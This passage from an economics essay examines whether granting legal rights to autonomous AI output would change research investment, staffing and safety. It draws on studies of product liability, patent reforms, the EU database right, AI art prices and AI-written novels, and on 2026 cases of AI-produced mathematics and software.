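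DuPont and the other suppliers kept inventing polymers, because implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no role in designing or producing the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though they didn't weigh this against any injuries avoided.

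They suggest AI and robotics could face the same problem. A company like Anthropic sells one general-purpose model to customers in many industries. If a drug start-up caused an accident and went bankrupt, its victims might sue the model's developer instead. The developer might then refuse to serve all drug laboratories, including careful ones. Raising k for the wrong company could stop the research without making anyone more careful.

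The third study is the most relevant to developers because the companies that made the products were the defendants. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major set of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Other firms in that category also slowed down, but by less. Patenting didn't fall, and the slowdown didn't spread to other categories. It ended soon after the litigation did.

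Galasso and Luo tested whether the lawsuits caused the slowdown by using two features of regulation that made lawsuits more or less likely. For some devices, the US Food and Drug Administration had collected accident reports in a database that it never made public, so potential plaintiffs knew less. In 2008, the Supreme Court protected the makers of devices that had passed the agency's strictest review from many claims under state law. Both comparisons supported the original result.

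Devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, judging by how often accident reports involved death or injury. Firms also filed more safety-related patents. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping risky products rather than redesigning them, but the patents suggest that at least some firms were working on safer designs. Galasso and Luo also cite their earlier research on CT scanners, which found that heavy media coverage of radiation accidents led the whole industry to innovate more, especially in features that limit radiation.

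Strict liability can still lead a firm to invest less in safety. In a model by Dawid and Muehlheusser, which Galasso and Luo cite, this happens because liability delays a new product and the delay reduces sales. The device firms seem to have avoided this, perhaps because they were large and had other products to sell during the long lawsuits. A young AI company with a single product might not be able to avoid it.

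## What patent reforms did to research

In the patent race models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a larger prize makes every firm spend more on research. An output right would enlarge the prize for autonomous work, so the worry about faster automation depends partly on whether real firms respond that way. Economists have tested this by studying what happened to research when governments strengthened, weakened or did without patents.

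### Japan's broader patents

Until 1988 a Japanese patent could contain only one independent claim, which was usually narrow. Critics called this the sashimi system because it sliced inventions so thin. *Do Stronger Patents Induce More Innovation?* (Sakakibara and Branstetter, 2001) gives the example of a new material that could contain 10 to 50 per cent of some ingredient. An American patent could cover the whole range, while a Japanese one covered only the percentage the inventor had used.

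Competitors could patent the gaps between these narrow patents. Fusion Systems, a small American company that invented a microwave lamp, had filed 20 patents in Japan by 1983. Mitsubishi Electric then filed 139 on closely related technology, which kept Fusion from closing the gaps in its own protection. Fusion and other American firms complained, and the US government pressed Japan to change its law. From January 1988, applicants could put many claims, and several related inventions, into one patent. Drug companies could also get up to five extra years of protection to make up for time spent on safety and efficacy testing.

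Japan's 1988 patent reform is a fairly good test of how such reforms affect research, because most of the pressure for it came from abroad, not from Japanese companies trying to protect research they were already planning. Sakakibara and Branstetter followed 307 Japanese manufacturers from 1981 to 1994. After adjusting for each firm's sales and investment opportunities, they found that research spending was about 54 per cent above its 1981 level in 1987 and about 50 per cent above it in 1988. Growth resumed in 1990 and stopped in 1992, when Japan went into recession.

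Japanese patent counts can't show whether firms invented more, since the reform changed how much fits into one patent. Sakakibara and Branstetter therefore also counted the same firms' American patents, whose rules hadn't changed. Their number had been growing since the early 1980s and didn't grow faster after the reform, and later patents cited them slightly less often than before. Firms that already patented heavily, and so had the most to gain, increased their research spending by less than other firms did. Even the 26 drug companies in the sample, which gained longer protection as well as broader patents, showed no significant increase.

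Companies responded to the new law by putting more claims in each patent, from an average of 1.2 in 1987 to 3.8 in 1993. Sakakibara and Branstetter estimate that combining claims this way cut the lifetime cost of protecting a typical invention by 69 per cent. The saving doesn't seem to have led to any extra research. An output right would offer a similar saving to a company that now pays a chemist mainly to qualify for a patent.

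The managers they interviewed suggested a reason. Outside agents wrote most of the patent documents, over 90 per cent of them at one company, and in-house patent departments often had little contact with the researchers. An output right might face the same problem. The drug company's patent attorney would stop asking which chemist to name, and the head of the laboratory might never hear about the change.

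The study's main weakness is that the reform applied to every Japanese firm at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Japan's economy was also booming at the time, which should have raised research spending, so Sakakibara and Branstetter treat their estimate as an upper limit. The result also depends on the date they use. They find an increase if they assume that firms anticipated the reform by a year, but they find a similar one if they date the reform to 1985, long before anyone could have expected it. They stress that failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there was none.

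### Patent changes in sixty countries

Japan's 1988 reform might have been unusual. In *The Empirical Impact of Intellectual Property Rights on Innovation*, Lerner identified 177 significant changes to patent law over 150 years in the sixty countries with the largest economies. These changes affected whether a country offered patents, how long they lasted, what they cost and when the government could revoke them. Nearly two-thirds of the 177 strengthened protection. Lerner left out changes in patent breadth, such as Japan's.

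A country's own patent count is a poor measure of invention just after a reform, because the new law changes what is worth patenting. Lerner therefore also counted the applications that the country's residents filed in Great Britain, where the law stayed relatively constant. For each reform, he compared filings two years after with filings two years before, then subtracted the growth predicted by the trend in ten countries with long records. If filings rose from 1,000 to 1,100 while the trend was a 20 per cent increase, he recorded a fall of 100.

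These are the average changes when countries with more filings count for more in the trend:

| Change in the law | Residents' filings in Britain | Residents' filings at home | Foreigners' filings in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger protection | −100 | −932 | +5,617 |
| Weaker or mixed | −137 | −408 | +501 |

Foreigners filed many more applications after a country strengthened its patents, so the reforms evidently made patents there more valuable. The country's own residents filed fewer than expected, both at home and in Britain. The fall in Britain is large compared with the average of 739 applications that residents filed there in the year of a reform.

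Residents' British filings fell after reforms that strengthened patents, but they fell by more after reforms that weakened them or were mixed, so the drop doesn't show that stronger patents discourage invention. Perhaps the countries that changed their laws, in whichever direction, were growing more slowly than the ten that set the trend. Still, the filings show no sign of the increase that a larger reward should have produced.

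Governments might also strengthen patents because invention at home is slowing down. Lerner tested for this using the timing of two international agreements that obliged countries to strengthen their laws, the Paris Convention of 1883 and the TRIPS agreement of the 1990s, and got similar results. He is more worried that patents are a crude measure of innovation and that five years may be too short to see the benefits. For example, foreign companies that arrive after a reform may at first hire away the best local researchers, and local firms may learn from them only later.

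An earlier version, *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years* (Lerner 2002), found that strengthening patents had more effect in richer countries and in countries where protection had been weak. This is the result most relevant to AI, because output rights would start from no protection, at least on paper, and many of the companies that wanted them would be in rich countries. In practice, though, a company that can name a chemist as the inventor already has fairly strong protection.

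Innovation can also increase after exclusive rights become less of an obstacle. Before 1877 each German state granted its own patents, and Prussia granted few. Donges and Selgert (2022) found that the number of exhibits at world's fairs rose significantly after the adoption of Prussian patent law. They credit the change with increasing competition and letting knowledge spread more freely.

### Inventing without patents

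World's fairs are useful for this kind of research because people exhibited inventions whether or not they had patented them. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (Moser, 2003) classifies nearly 33,000 exhibits from the catalogues of London's Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 and Philadelphia's Centennial Exhibition of 1876. Committees in each country had chosen the exhibits for novelty and usefulness. The main comparison covers northern Europe, where Switzerland and Denmark had no effective patent law in 1851 and the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869.

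Switzerland and Denmark had no patents in 1851. That year Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants, second only to Belgium with 117, and Denmark sent 37, which was the median. After accounting for population and other differences between countries, Moser found no evidence that patent laws raised the number of innovations.

But the Swiss and the Danes invented different things from their neighbours. About a quarter of their exhibits were scientific instruments, including watches and optical devices. In Britain the share was 8 per cent, and it was no higher than 14 per cent in any of the compared countries that had a proper patent law. In the Netherlands, food processing grew from 11 per cent of exhibits in 1851 to more than a third in 1876, after the country had abolished patents.

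Instruments and processed food were easy to protect by secrecy. Twelve experts at the London fair tried to reconstruct a Swiss inventor's watch springs and failed. Two Dutch firms began making margarine after its French inventor, who thought his French patent protected him, told them how. One firm then developed a more palatable version and kept the method secret. Its rival still hadn't worked it out by 1905. British inventors, who could choose between patents and secrecy, mentioned a patent for fewer than one in ten instruments but for almost four in ten manufacturing machines. Moser (2012) calculated that 89 per cent of British exhibits in 1851 had no patent.

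The evidence on the direction of research comes from very few countries, and those without patents were all small. Switzerland might have specialised in watches even with patents. Moser replies that the country became a leading centre only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and that most of the growth was in towns where watchmaking was fairly new. The Dutch case has the advantage of comparing one country before and after a change in the law. However, food processing was also growing in countries that had patents, where its estimated share rose from about 4 per cent to nearly 16 per cent. Abolishing patents can therefore explain only part of the Dutch increase.

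### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

When a patent's term starts may also influence what companies research. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied cancer drugs, which companies usually patent before they start clinical trials. Since a patent lasts 20 years from filing, a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales.

Two prostate cancer trials show how large the difference can be. One tested a treatment for advanced cancer and took three years. The other tested a treatment for early-stage cancer and took 18, because most of the patients would live for years regardless and researchers had to wait to see whether it helped. A company that filed for a patent on the first day would have 17 years of protection left after the short trial and two after the long one, before any extension. A private company paid for the short trial, and the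 US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

In Budish and colleagues' model, a company develops an invention if

EML × π ≥ c

where EML is the effective monopoly life, meaning the years of protected sales with later years counting for less, π is the profit in each of those years and c is the cost of development. Suppose each prostate treatment would earn $100 million a year and cost $600 million to develop. Ignoring the discount for later years, the first would earn $1.7 billion under patent and the second $200 million. The company would develop only the first, even if the second would save more lives.

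Budish and colleagues tested whether companies behave this way by matching a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patient survival data. They divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer, and used five-year survival as a proxy for how long a trial would take. Cancers that had spread through the body had a survival rate of about 10 per cent and nearly 12,000 trials, while localised cancers had a survival rate of about 70 per cent and around 6,000 trials. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 9 per cent fewer trials.

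Evidence from blood cancers helps to rule out the possibility that early cancers have fewer trials simply because they offer fewer scientific opportunities or because their patients are less willing to pay for treatment. Regulators often approve blood cancer drugs based on blood and bone-marrow measurements, so a trial can be short even if patients live a long time. Among blood cancers, the groups with higher survival did not have fewer trials. At any given survival rate, blood cancers had on average about twice as many trials as other cancers.

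Public funders, who don't need a patent to justify a trial, also favoured short trials, but less strongly than companies did. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, almost all were publicly funded.

Budish and colleagues can't say how much of this is due to patents. Managers who care too much about next year's profits would also avoid long trials, and there was no patent reform that could separate the two explanations. Budish and colleagues estimate that a one-year change in time to market alters research investment by 7 to 23 per cent, but this figure includes both effects.

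A patent's term keeps running during safety checks. If a compound would earn $120 million in each year of protection, a two-month check that postponed its launch would cost the company $20 million in protected sales. Without a patent, the company would lose only what it could earn before imitators arrived. Granting patents on autonomous output would give owners a new reason to avoid delay after filing, on top of the race to file first. Some laws restore part of the patent term lost to required tests, and American law adds exclusivity for trials in children, but a company that adds its own laboratory check would usually get no extra protection.

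### Later research on protected inventions

Rights can also discourage *follow-on innovation*, the research and products that build on an earlier invention. For example, a company might want to sell a diagnostic test based on a gene whose sequence another company controls. If they can't agree on a licence, the first company may never develop the test.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the sequencing of human genes by the public Human Genome Project and a private firm, Celera. The public project released its data within a day. Celera sold access to its data and required a licence for any commercial discovery, though academics could use the data freely for non-commercial research. Celera protected its data through contracts rather than patents. This protection covered 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study and lasted two years at most, from 2001 until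 the public project had sequenced the same genes.

By 2009 researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others. Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also looked at what happened to each gene when its protection ended, and compared Celera genes that entered the public domain early with those that entered late. She concluded that the protection reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

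Short-lived protection thus had effects that lasted for years. Williams doesn't claim the world would have been better off without Celera, though. The hope of selling its data may have brought the company into the race, and its arrival may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome.

Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications. The patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented. Using two methods that accounted for this, they found that gene patents had no important effect on follow-on innovation, on average. One possible reason is that patents require publication and don't restrict sharing the information, while Celera's customers had to agree not to redistribute its data.

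In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied patents from many industries that the Federal Circuit struck down. A computer program randomly assigns three judges to each case, and some judges are more inclined than others to invalidate patents, so whether a patent survives depends partly on chance. Galasso and Schankerman used this randomness to estimate how invalidating a patent affects later research. Later patents must still cite an invalidated patent as earlier work, so citations show how much research continues to build on it.

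On average, invalidating a patent raised citations to it by about 50 per cent. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it reflected new research rather than publicity from the court case. Almost all of the increase came from small firms building on patents that had belonged to large ones.

Patents that reach the Federal Circuit are far more valuable than most, so the average patent probably blocks less. The study also can't show what would happen if a type of patent had never existed. The owners had already made their inventions expecting to keep their rights, and some might not have bothered otherwise.

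### Why drugs and software differ

The effect averaged 50 per cent but differed sharply between industries. Invalidating patents increased later research in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments. Galasso and Schankerman found no effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. Data on new products confirmed the difference between medical instruments and drugs.

They explain it by how licence negotiations succeed or fail. Suppose a follow-on product costs $10 million to develop and is equally likely to be worth $18 million or $12 million. Two companies could develop it, and they know its value, but the owner of the original patent doesn't. The owner can offer one of them a licence for a fixed fee. That company would accept a fee of $2 million whatever the product is worth, but would accept $8 million only if it is worth $18 million. The higher fee brings in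 $4 million on average, so the owner asks for $8 million, and half the time nobody develops the product.

Without the patent, neither company needs permission, but each may hold back for fear that both will invest and only one will get the patent on the new product. In Galasso and Schankerman's model, somebody then develops it 77 per cent of the time. A patent can also make development more likely. If the chance of the higher value were only one in five, the owner would settle for $2 million and the product would always be developed, compared with 64 per cent of the time without a patent.

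Negotiations are most likely to fail in patent thickets. A phone or a large program may depend on hundreds of patents with different owners, and one owner can stop a developer who has reached agreement with all the others. A medicine requires fewer agreements because it usually depends on a few patents, and often on one covering the molecule. Buyers and sellers can tell what that patent covers.

Drugs are also where inventors have the most to gain from exclusivity, because pills are easy to copy and trials are expensive. Software firms gain less from patents because copyright stops others from copying human-written code, a program that runs on the company's own servers can stay secret, and the product may be out of date long before a patent expires. So the case for patents is strongest in drugs, where they also appear to do the least damage to later research, and weaker in software, where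 they are more likely to hinder it.

But drug research doesn't always respond to stronger patents. The Japanese companies that gained up to five extra years of protection in 1988 didn't noticeably increase their research. An earlier Japanese reform comes closer to an output right, because it created a new kind of protection instead of extending an old one. In 1976 Japan began to allow patents on chemical products, including medicines. Aoki and Saiki (2005), in *Implications of Product Patents*, compared the years before and after, and found signs that the domestic drug market became more concentrated and that the quality of drug innovation changed. As in 1988, other things were also changing in Japan, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused all of this.

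### What carries over to AI

The weak response to broader patents is some reason to doubt that an output right would cause a rush of extra research. It is weaker evidence that people would keep their jobs in that research. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a project, half on chemists and half on computing. If it dismissed the chemists and spent everything on computing, Sakakibara and Branstetter's method would show no change. None of these studies measured how much of the work people did or whether the work was safe, because until recently little could be invented without people.

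Moser's results on the direction of innovation may be a better guide. Under the human-input requirement, the owner of an autonomous AI system is in much the same position as a Swiss watchmaker in 1851. The owner has reason to use the system for things that can be kept secret, such as improvements to a factory process or software for internal use, but to keep a chemist involved in work on a medicine or a new material in order to get the patent. An output right would remove the need to involve a chemist for legal protection, so autonomous work would probably shift towards medicines, materials and other products that are easy to copy.

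The effect on safety could go either way. Developing these products often means handling dangerous chemicals or organisms, so losing a chemist who checks the work could matter more there. But a regulator has to approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, while a secret factory process may get much less outside attention.

The differences between industries suggest that lawmakers shouldn't expect one rule to affect every industry the same way. In drugs, an output right might encourage companies to pay for trials of molecules that AI systems found, without slowing later research much. In software, many large portfolios of AI-generated patents could make it harder for small firms to build on existing programs or make them more secure. The genome studies indicate that the terms of access matter as well as who owns the right. A developer that didn't patent its system's discoveries but restricted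 access to them by contract could slow later research more than one that patented and published them.

The cost and speed of inventing have also changed since all of these studies. A Japanese manufacturer that wanted to do more research in 1988 had to hire scientists and build laboratories. That takes years, which may explain part of the weak response. The owner of an AI system can start hundreds of agents overnight. Research done entirely on computers could now increase much faster after a new right is introduced than research did after any reform in Lerner's data. But drug trials are still slow and expensive, so the findings about the patent clock probably still apply to medicine.

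In November 2025, the US patent office began treating AI as a tool of the human inventor, which may have accidentally created a better experiment. The change matters more to companies that depend on American patents than to those that file mostly elsewhere. Researchers could test how a looser human-input requirement affects staffing and safety by comparing the two groups before and after the change, looking at how many chemists they employ per project and how often their laboratories report accidents. The study would need records that companies rarely publish.

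## Rights for works made with little human creativity

Two existing rights are closer to an output right than the patent reforms, which all concerned inventions made by people. The European Union protects databases that took no creativity to compile, and Britain gives copyright to works that have no human author. The effect of denying such a right can be studied in the United States, where a court ruled in August 2023 that a picture made by AI alone has no copyright. Freelancers there were selling AI art before and after the decision.

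### The EU database right

In EU law, a database is a collection of separate items, such as court judgments or company records, arranged so that a user can look each one up. Before 1996, European countries protected databases by copyright but disagreed about how much creativity this required. In Britain and Ireland, hard work in gathering the material was enough, a standard lawyers call *sweat of the brow*. France and the Netherlands required the result to show the author's personality. Britain seemed to have a clear lead in making databases, which suggested that its easier standard attracted investment.

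The Database Directive of 1996 applied a stricter copyright standard across the EU and created a special right for databases that did not meet it. A maker qualifies by investing substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. For 15 years, nobody else may copy or republish all or a substantial part of the database without permission, and a substantial new investment starts another term. The right needs no registration, and only makers based in the EU can hold it.

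Money, equipment and people's work all count as investment under the database right, so a publisher that replaced its clerks with software could keep it. In that respect, the database right resembles an output right. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) explains that lawmakers hoped the right would lead companies to build more databases and help Europe catch up with the United States.

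The first official review, the European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), found little sign of this. It used the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial reference work, which listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998, the year the directive was due to take effect. The number rose to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. The review concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases.

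The number began to fall just as the last of the fifteen member states were putting the directive into national law, which is awkward for the right's supporters. The United States never adopted such a right. Congress considered several bills, but lawmakers worried that the bills would indirectly create property in data and thought databases already had enough protection. American production grew anyway. According to the European Commission, Europe's share of the directory's entries fell from 33 to 24 per cent between 2002 and 2004, while the American share rose from 62 to 72 per cent. The ratio then stayed at roughly three American databases to each European one, with 14,604 American and 4,684 European databases listed in 2013.

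These counts are a crude measure of investment. A short bibliography and a vast legal service each count as one entry in the directory, so the counts would not show a shift towards bigger or better databases. The Commission and its contractor asked the industry for better statistics and got none. The comparison with the United States is also flawed because American publishers had a huge home market in a single language, which may have mattered more than any difference in the law. The European figures rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, but the Commission links this to traditional databases going online.

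The EU total is also hard to interpret because the directive strengthened protection in some countries and weakened it in others. A French publisher with a plain list of companies gained a right it had lacked. A British publisher with a similar list could no longer get copyright for its effort alone, and received a shorter right instead. Because the total combines both countries, an opposite effect in Britain could hide a real one in France. Comparing those two countries would be a better test than comparing Europe with the United States. The totals make it unlikely that the right caused a large, lasting boom, but they don't rule out a modest effect.

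### Why owners value a right that didn't change their plans

Publishers told the European Commission in 2005 that the database right was crucial to their continued success. In a 2017 public consultation, 50.8 per cent of database owners said it had encouraged investment in advanced data processing or stimulated the production of databases. But most owners in a separate survey for the same evaluation said the directive hadn't influenced their decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents. Both surveys were small, with 113 and 171 responses, and people chose whether to take part.

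The second survey is probably the better guide to behaviour because it asked owners about their own decisions, but the two surveys' answers needn't conflict. Owners told the European Commission that they mainly value the right as protection against outsiders, such as a company that uses software to copy data from their websites. Owners' contracts with customers don't bind these outsiders. Experts added that companies generally ignore the right when they draft contracts and turn to it once a dispute has started.

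A right can therefore be valuable to an owner who would have built the database anyway. Similarly, an output right could raise the drug company's profit on molecules that its AI system was going to design regardless, with little effect on how much autonomous work the company had the system do.

The EU's Court of Justice had a similar concern in November 2004, when it ruled on horse-racing lists and football fixtures. The British Horseracing Board wanted to stop the bookmaker William Hill from using its lists of runners. The court held that money counts towards the database right only if it was spent on obtaining existing data rather than creating new data. A racing authority has to decide which horses are running to hold a race, so it will produce the list with or without a reward. The Commission observes that football leagues have kept producing fixture lists without the right.

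That distinction would exclude much AI output from the EU's reward for investment. Suppose the drug company's system designs a million molecules and stores them in a database. The computing bill is a cost of creating data, so it wouldn't count. Checks that the system ran while designing the molecules probably wouldn't either, because the court refused to count checks made while drawing up the lists of runners. A competitor that paid for staff or software to collect a million known molecules from published papers could qualify.

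The line is hard to draw when one machine both records data and sorts it, as the sensors on an industrial robot do in the Commission's example. The EU's Data Act of 2023 has since settled that case by excluding data generated by connected products from the database right, but it wasn't written with generated molecules or pictures in mind.

In 2005 the Commission considered repealing the right and predicted considerable resistance from the industry. The 2018 evaluation again found no proven effect on production, though it described the evidence as limited. The right is still in force. A legislature that granted an output right as an experiment might have the same difficulty ending it, because owners would defend it whether or not it had led them to invest.

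### Who has used the British rule

Britain's 1988 rule on computer-generated works is easier to satisfy than the database right because it requires no substantial investment. If easy protection attracts investment in autonomous output, Britain should have had an advantage over most countries for more than thirty years.

After a consultation on AI and intellectual property, the UK government decided in 2022 to keep copyright protection for computer-generated works, because it had no evidence that the protection did any harm and AI was still at an early stage. In March 2026 it proposed abolishing the protection for lack of evidence that anyone used it. The government had mostly changed the burden of proof, from requiring evidence of harm before removing the protection to requiring evidence of benefit before keeping it.

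Use of the rule would be hard to detect because British copyright arises without registration. A company could license computer-generated pictures and leave no public record that it relied on the rule. It would have to prove its right only if somebody copied a picture and refused to pay. The shortage of court cases could mean that nobody relies on the rule, or that nobody has yet needed to argue about it.

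The rule also had little to protect for most of its existence, because until image and text generators became popular in 2022, a person had usually made enough creative choices to count as an ordinary author. The relevant test has therefore lasted only a few years, and during that time lawyers have doubted whether a work with no author can be original enough for copyright. An investor wouldn't pay much extra for a right that the first court to consider it might reject.

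The incentive is also weaker because copyright depends mainly on where the copying happens, and under the Berne Convention countries generally protect foreign authors on the same terms as their own. A British studio that sells AI pictures to Americans has to rely on American law, while an American studio should generally be able to claim the British protection when someone copies its pictures in Britain. So neither studio gains much by moving its work to London. If a picture earns 5 per cent of its income in Britain and copying would halve that income, the British rule raises the picture's total earnings by only about 2.5 per cent.

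Britain has not had an investment boom, but that is weak evidence about what a similar rule would do in the United States, where the market is much larger. The EU database right was better designed to attract investment, because only companies based in the EU could hold it, yet even that right had no proven effect on investment.

### The price of AI art after an American ruling

In August 2023, Judge Beryl Howell upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register Stephen Thaler's picture. In *AI art in the gig economy*, Li, Cheah and Kim (2025) investigated how the lack of copyright affected online labour markets. According to Yang and Zhang, the study found that the price of AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 per cent.

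A fall of that size suggests that customers care about owning what they commission. A company that buys a logo wants to stop competitors from using it and will pay less for one anybody may copy. If a project cost $100 before the ruling and the whole fall came from this concern, copyright was worth $32 to the customer.

The ruling barely changed the law, however. The Copyright Office was already refusing to protect pictures made by AI alone, and freelancers who reworked a picture by hand could still own their changes. So customers may have begun to value AI art less in general after reading about a case that didn't apply to much of it. If so, confusion caused part of the fall, and clearer guidance could have reversed some of it without any new right.

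Prices were also falling because image generators were getting better and cheaper and more people were learning to use them. The mix of projects could have changed too. If the freelancers who did the most work by hand stopped describing their pictures as AI art, the projects that kept the label would have been simpler and cheaper, even if no freelancer had cut prices.

These explanations have different consequences for human work. If customers wanted AI art less, freelancers would sell fewer projects. If new sellers were entering the market, the number of projects would rise while the price fell. If freelancers responded by doing more by hand, the human share would rise. A lower average price would be consistent with all three explanations, since the price would fall in the first two cases and could fall among the remaining AI projects in the third.

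Freelancers had good reason to add human work. In the $100 example, a seller who could restore the customer's confidence in the copyright would recover up to $32, while ten minutes of editing would cost about $5 at the wage assumed earlier. But a seller who spends only $10 on each picture still makes $58 at the lower price, and might carry on as before. Customers would also find it hard to tell whether ten minutes of editing was enough for copyright.

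Within days of the ruling, Fiverr (2023), a marketplace for freelance services, used it in advertising. In a published statement, its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, supported the decision and told customers that they were buying "authentic copyrightable services because you're always dealing with humans". That goes too far, because a human freelancer can pass on an unedited picture from an image generator, and selling it doesn't make the freelancer its author. The statement shows that Fiverr thought human involvement had become a selling point, but it is marketing and doesn't report how long Fiverr's sellers spent on each picture.

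### China as a comparison

China should offer the opposite test, because its courts began to protect some AI pictures a few months after the American ruling. According to Yang and Zhang, the presiding judge in one of the Chinese cases said in an interview that copyright for AI content could encourage people to use AI and so attract investment to the industry. This is close to Abbott's argument for patents. If the judge's argument is right, prices or output on Chinese art platforms should have risen after the first decision, compared with work that the decision didn't affect.

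Researchers don't seem to have published such a comparison, and it would be difficult to do well. One Chinese court's decision doesn't generally bind the others. Some later plaintiffs lost, including the chair designer whose case is discussed in Chatterton and Zhang's *A Chinese Court Finds That AI-Generated Images Are Not Protected by Copyright* (2025). A designer who followed the news might have felt well protected at the end of 2023 but much less so by the summer of 2025.

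Winning may not be worth much either. The Changshu court ordered the defendants to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, to cover both the plaintiff's losses and expenses. That amount could matter to a freelancer, but it would hardly persuade a company to build a business around AI pictures.

Protection in China also still depends on a documented human contribution. The National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025) reports that in a dispute over a picture of a cat pendant, the court required evidence even of the creative thinking behind the picture. A rise in Chinese prices would therefore show the value of requiring less human input, but not what would happen if a country required none.

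### Novels that grew in number without a new right

The freelance study is evidence that legal protection can affect the price of AI output. There is less evidence that it affects how much people produce or how much of the work they leave to AI. The market for self-published novels suggests that production can grow very fast without any change in the law.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) covers 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran AI-detection software on the full text of the books and matched them with daily sales records. Books in which the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI rose from almost none of the observed sales in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of them brought in $643,000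 in sales, before Amazon's share.

Under American law, many of these authors presumably didn't fully own the text they were selling, but that doesn't seem to have stopped them. Readers have no reason to care, since they don't need the exclusive right to publish a romance in order to read it, but a company buying a logo does need exclusivity. A lack of copyright should therefore reduce the price of commissioned art far more than the price of a novel.

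The authors may also have had most of the benefits of copyright in practice. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that none of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Anyone who wanted to copy one would have had to guess which passages they could legally copy, and most people would assume a novel with an author's name on the cover was protected. The boom is therefore a poor test of how authors would behave if everybody knew their text had no copyright. The data also include no second country with stronger protection, so they can't show how many more books an output right would have added.

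Of 385 author names that released more books with substantial AI text after their first such book, 287 published more books per month than before. The most prolific published dozens of books a year, nearly all with substantial AI text. Some authors use several pen names, so their real totals are probably higher. Nobody recorded how long these authors spent writing or editing, but a person who finishes a novel every two weeks can't be giving each one much attention.

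## What deployed systems show about why humans are removed

AI output also grew quickly without a new legal right in fields other than novels. In 2026, companies let AI systems work on harder problems in mathematics and software, where an output right would have been worth little or nothing. Some of these companies published the staff, time and money involved, so their savings from using fewer people can be compared with what an output right might have added.

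### Mathematics from single prompts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

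Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372, so if failures cost as much as successes, it spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem with a result. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Even $11,000 is perhaps a month's pay for a research mathematician, who could spend years on one of these problems.

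Some results cost far more. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had solved that problem and more than 100 others.

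People had still chosen the problems and written the prompts. For ten results that OpenAI released in the summer, they also prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that the mathematical arguments came from the company's AI system and that claiming human authorship of such a proof would misrepresent how it came about. Unlike a drug company with a new molecule, OpenAI had little to lose by being candid, because patent law excludes mathematical theorems no matter who proves them, and copyright covers only the wording of a proof. An ordinary output right would therefore have added almost nothing. OpenAI says it wants to advance human knowledge. It also plans to release the model, and hundreds of solved problems are good advertising for it.

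A computer can also do much of the checking in mathematics. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each logical step. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. A wrong proof can waste other mathematicians' time, but it doesn't injure anyone the way a wrong step in a chemistry laboratory can.

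### Two software rewrites

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent a class of memory errors that kept causing crashes.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Two other copies checked each piece of code for mistakes without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Bun's existing tests, which make about a million separate checks, then showed whether the new version behaved like the old one.

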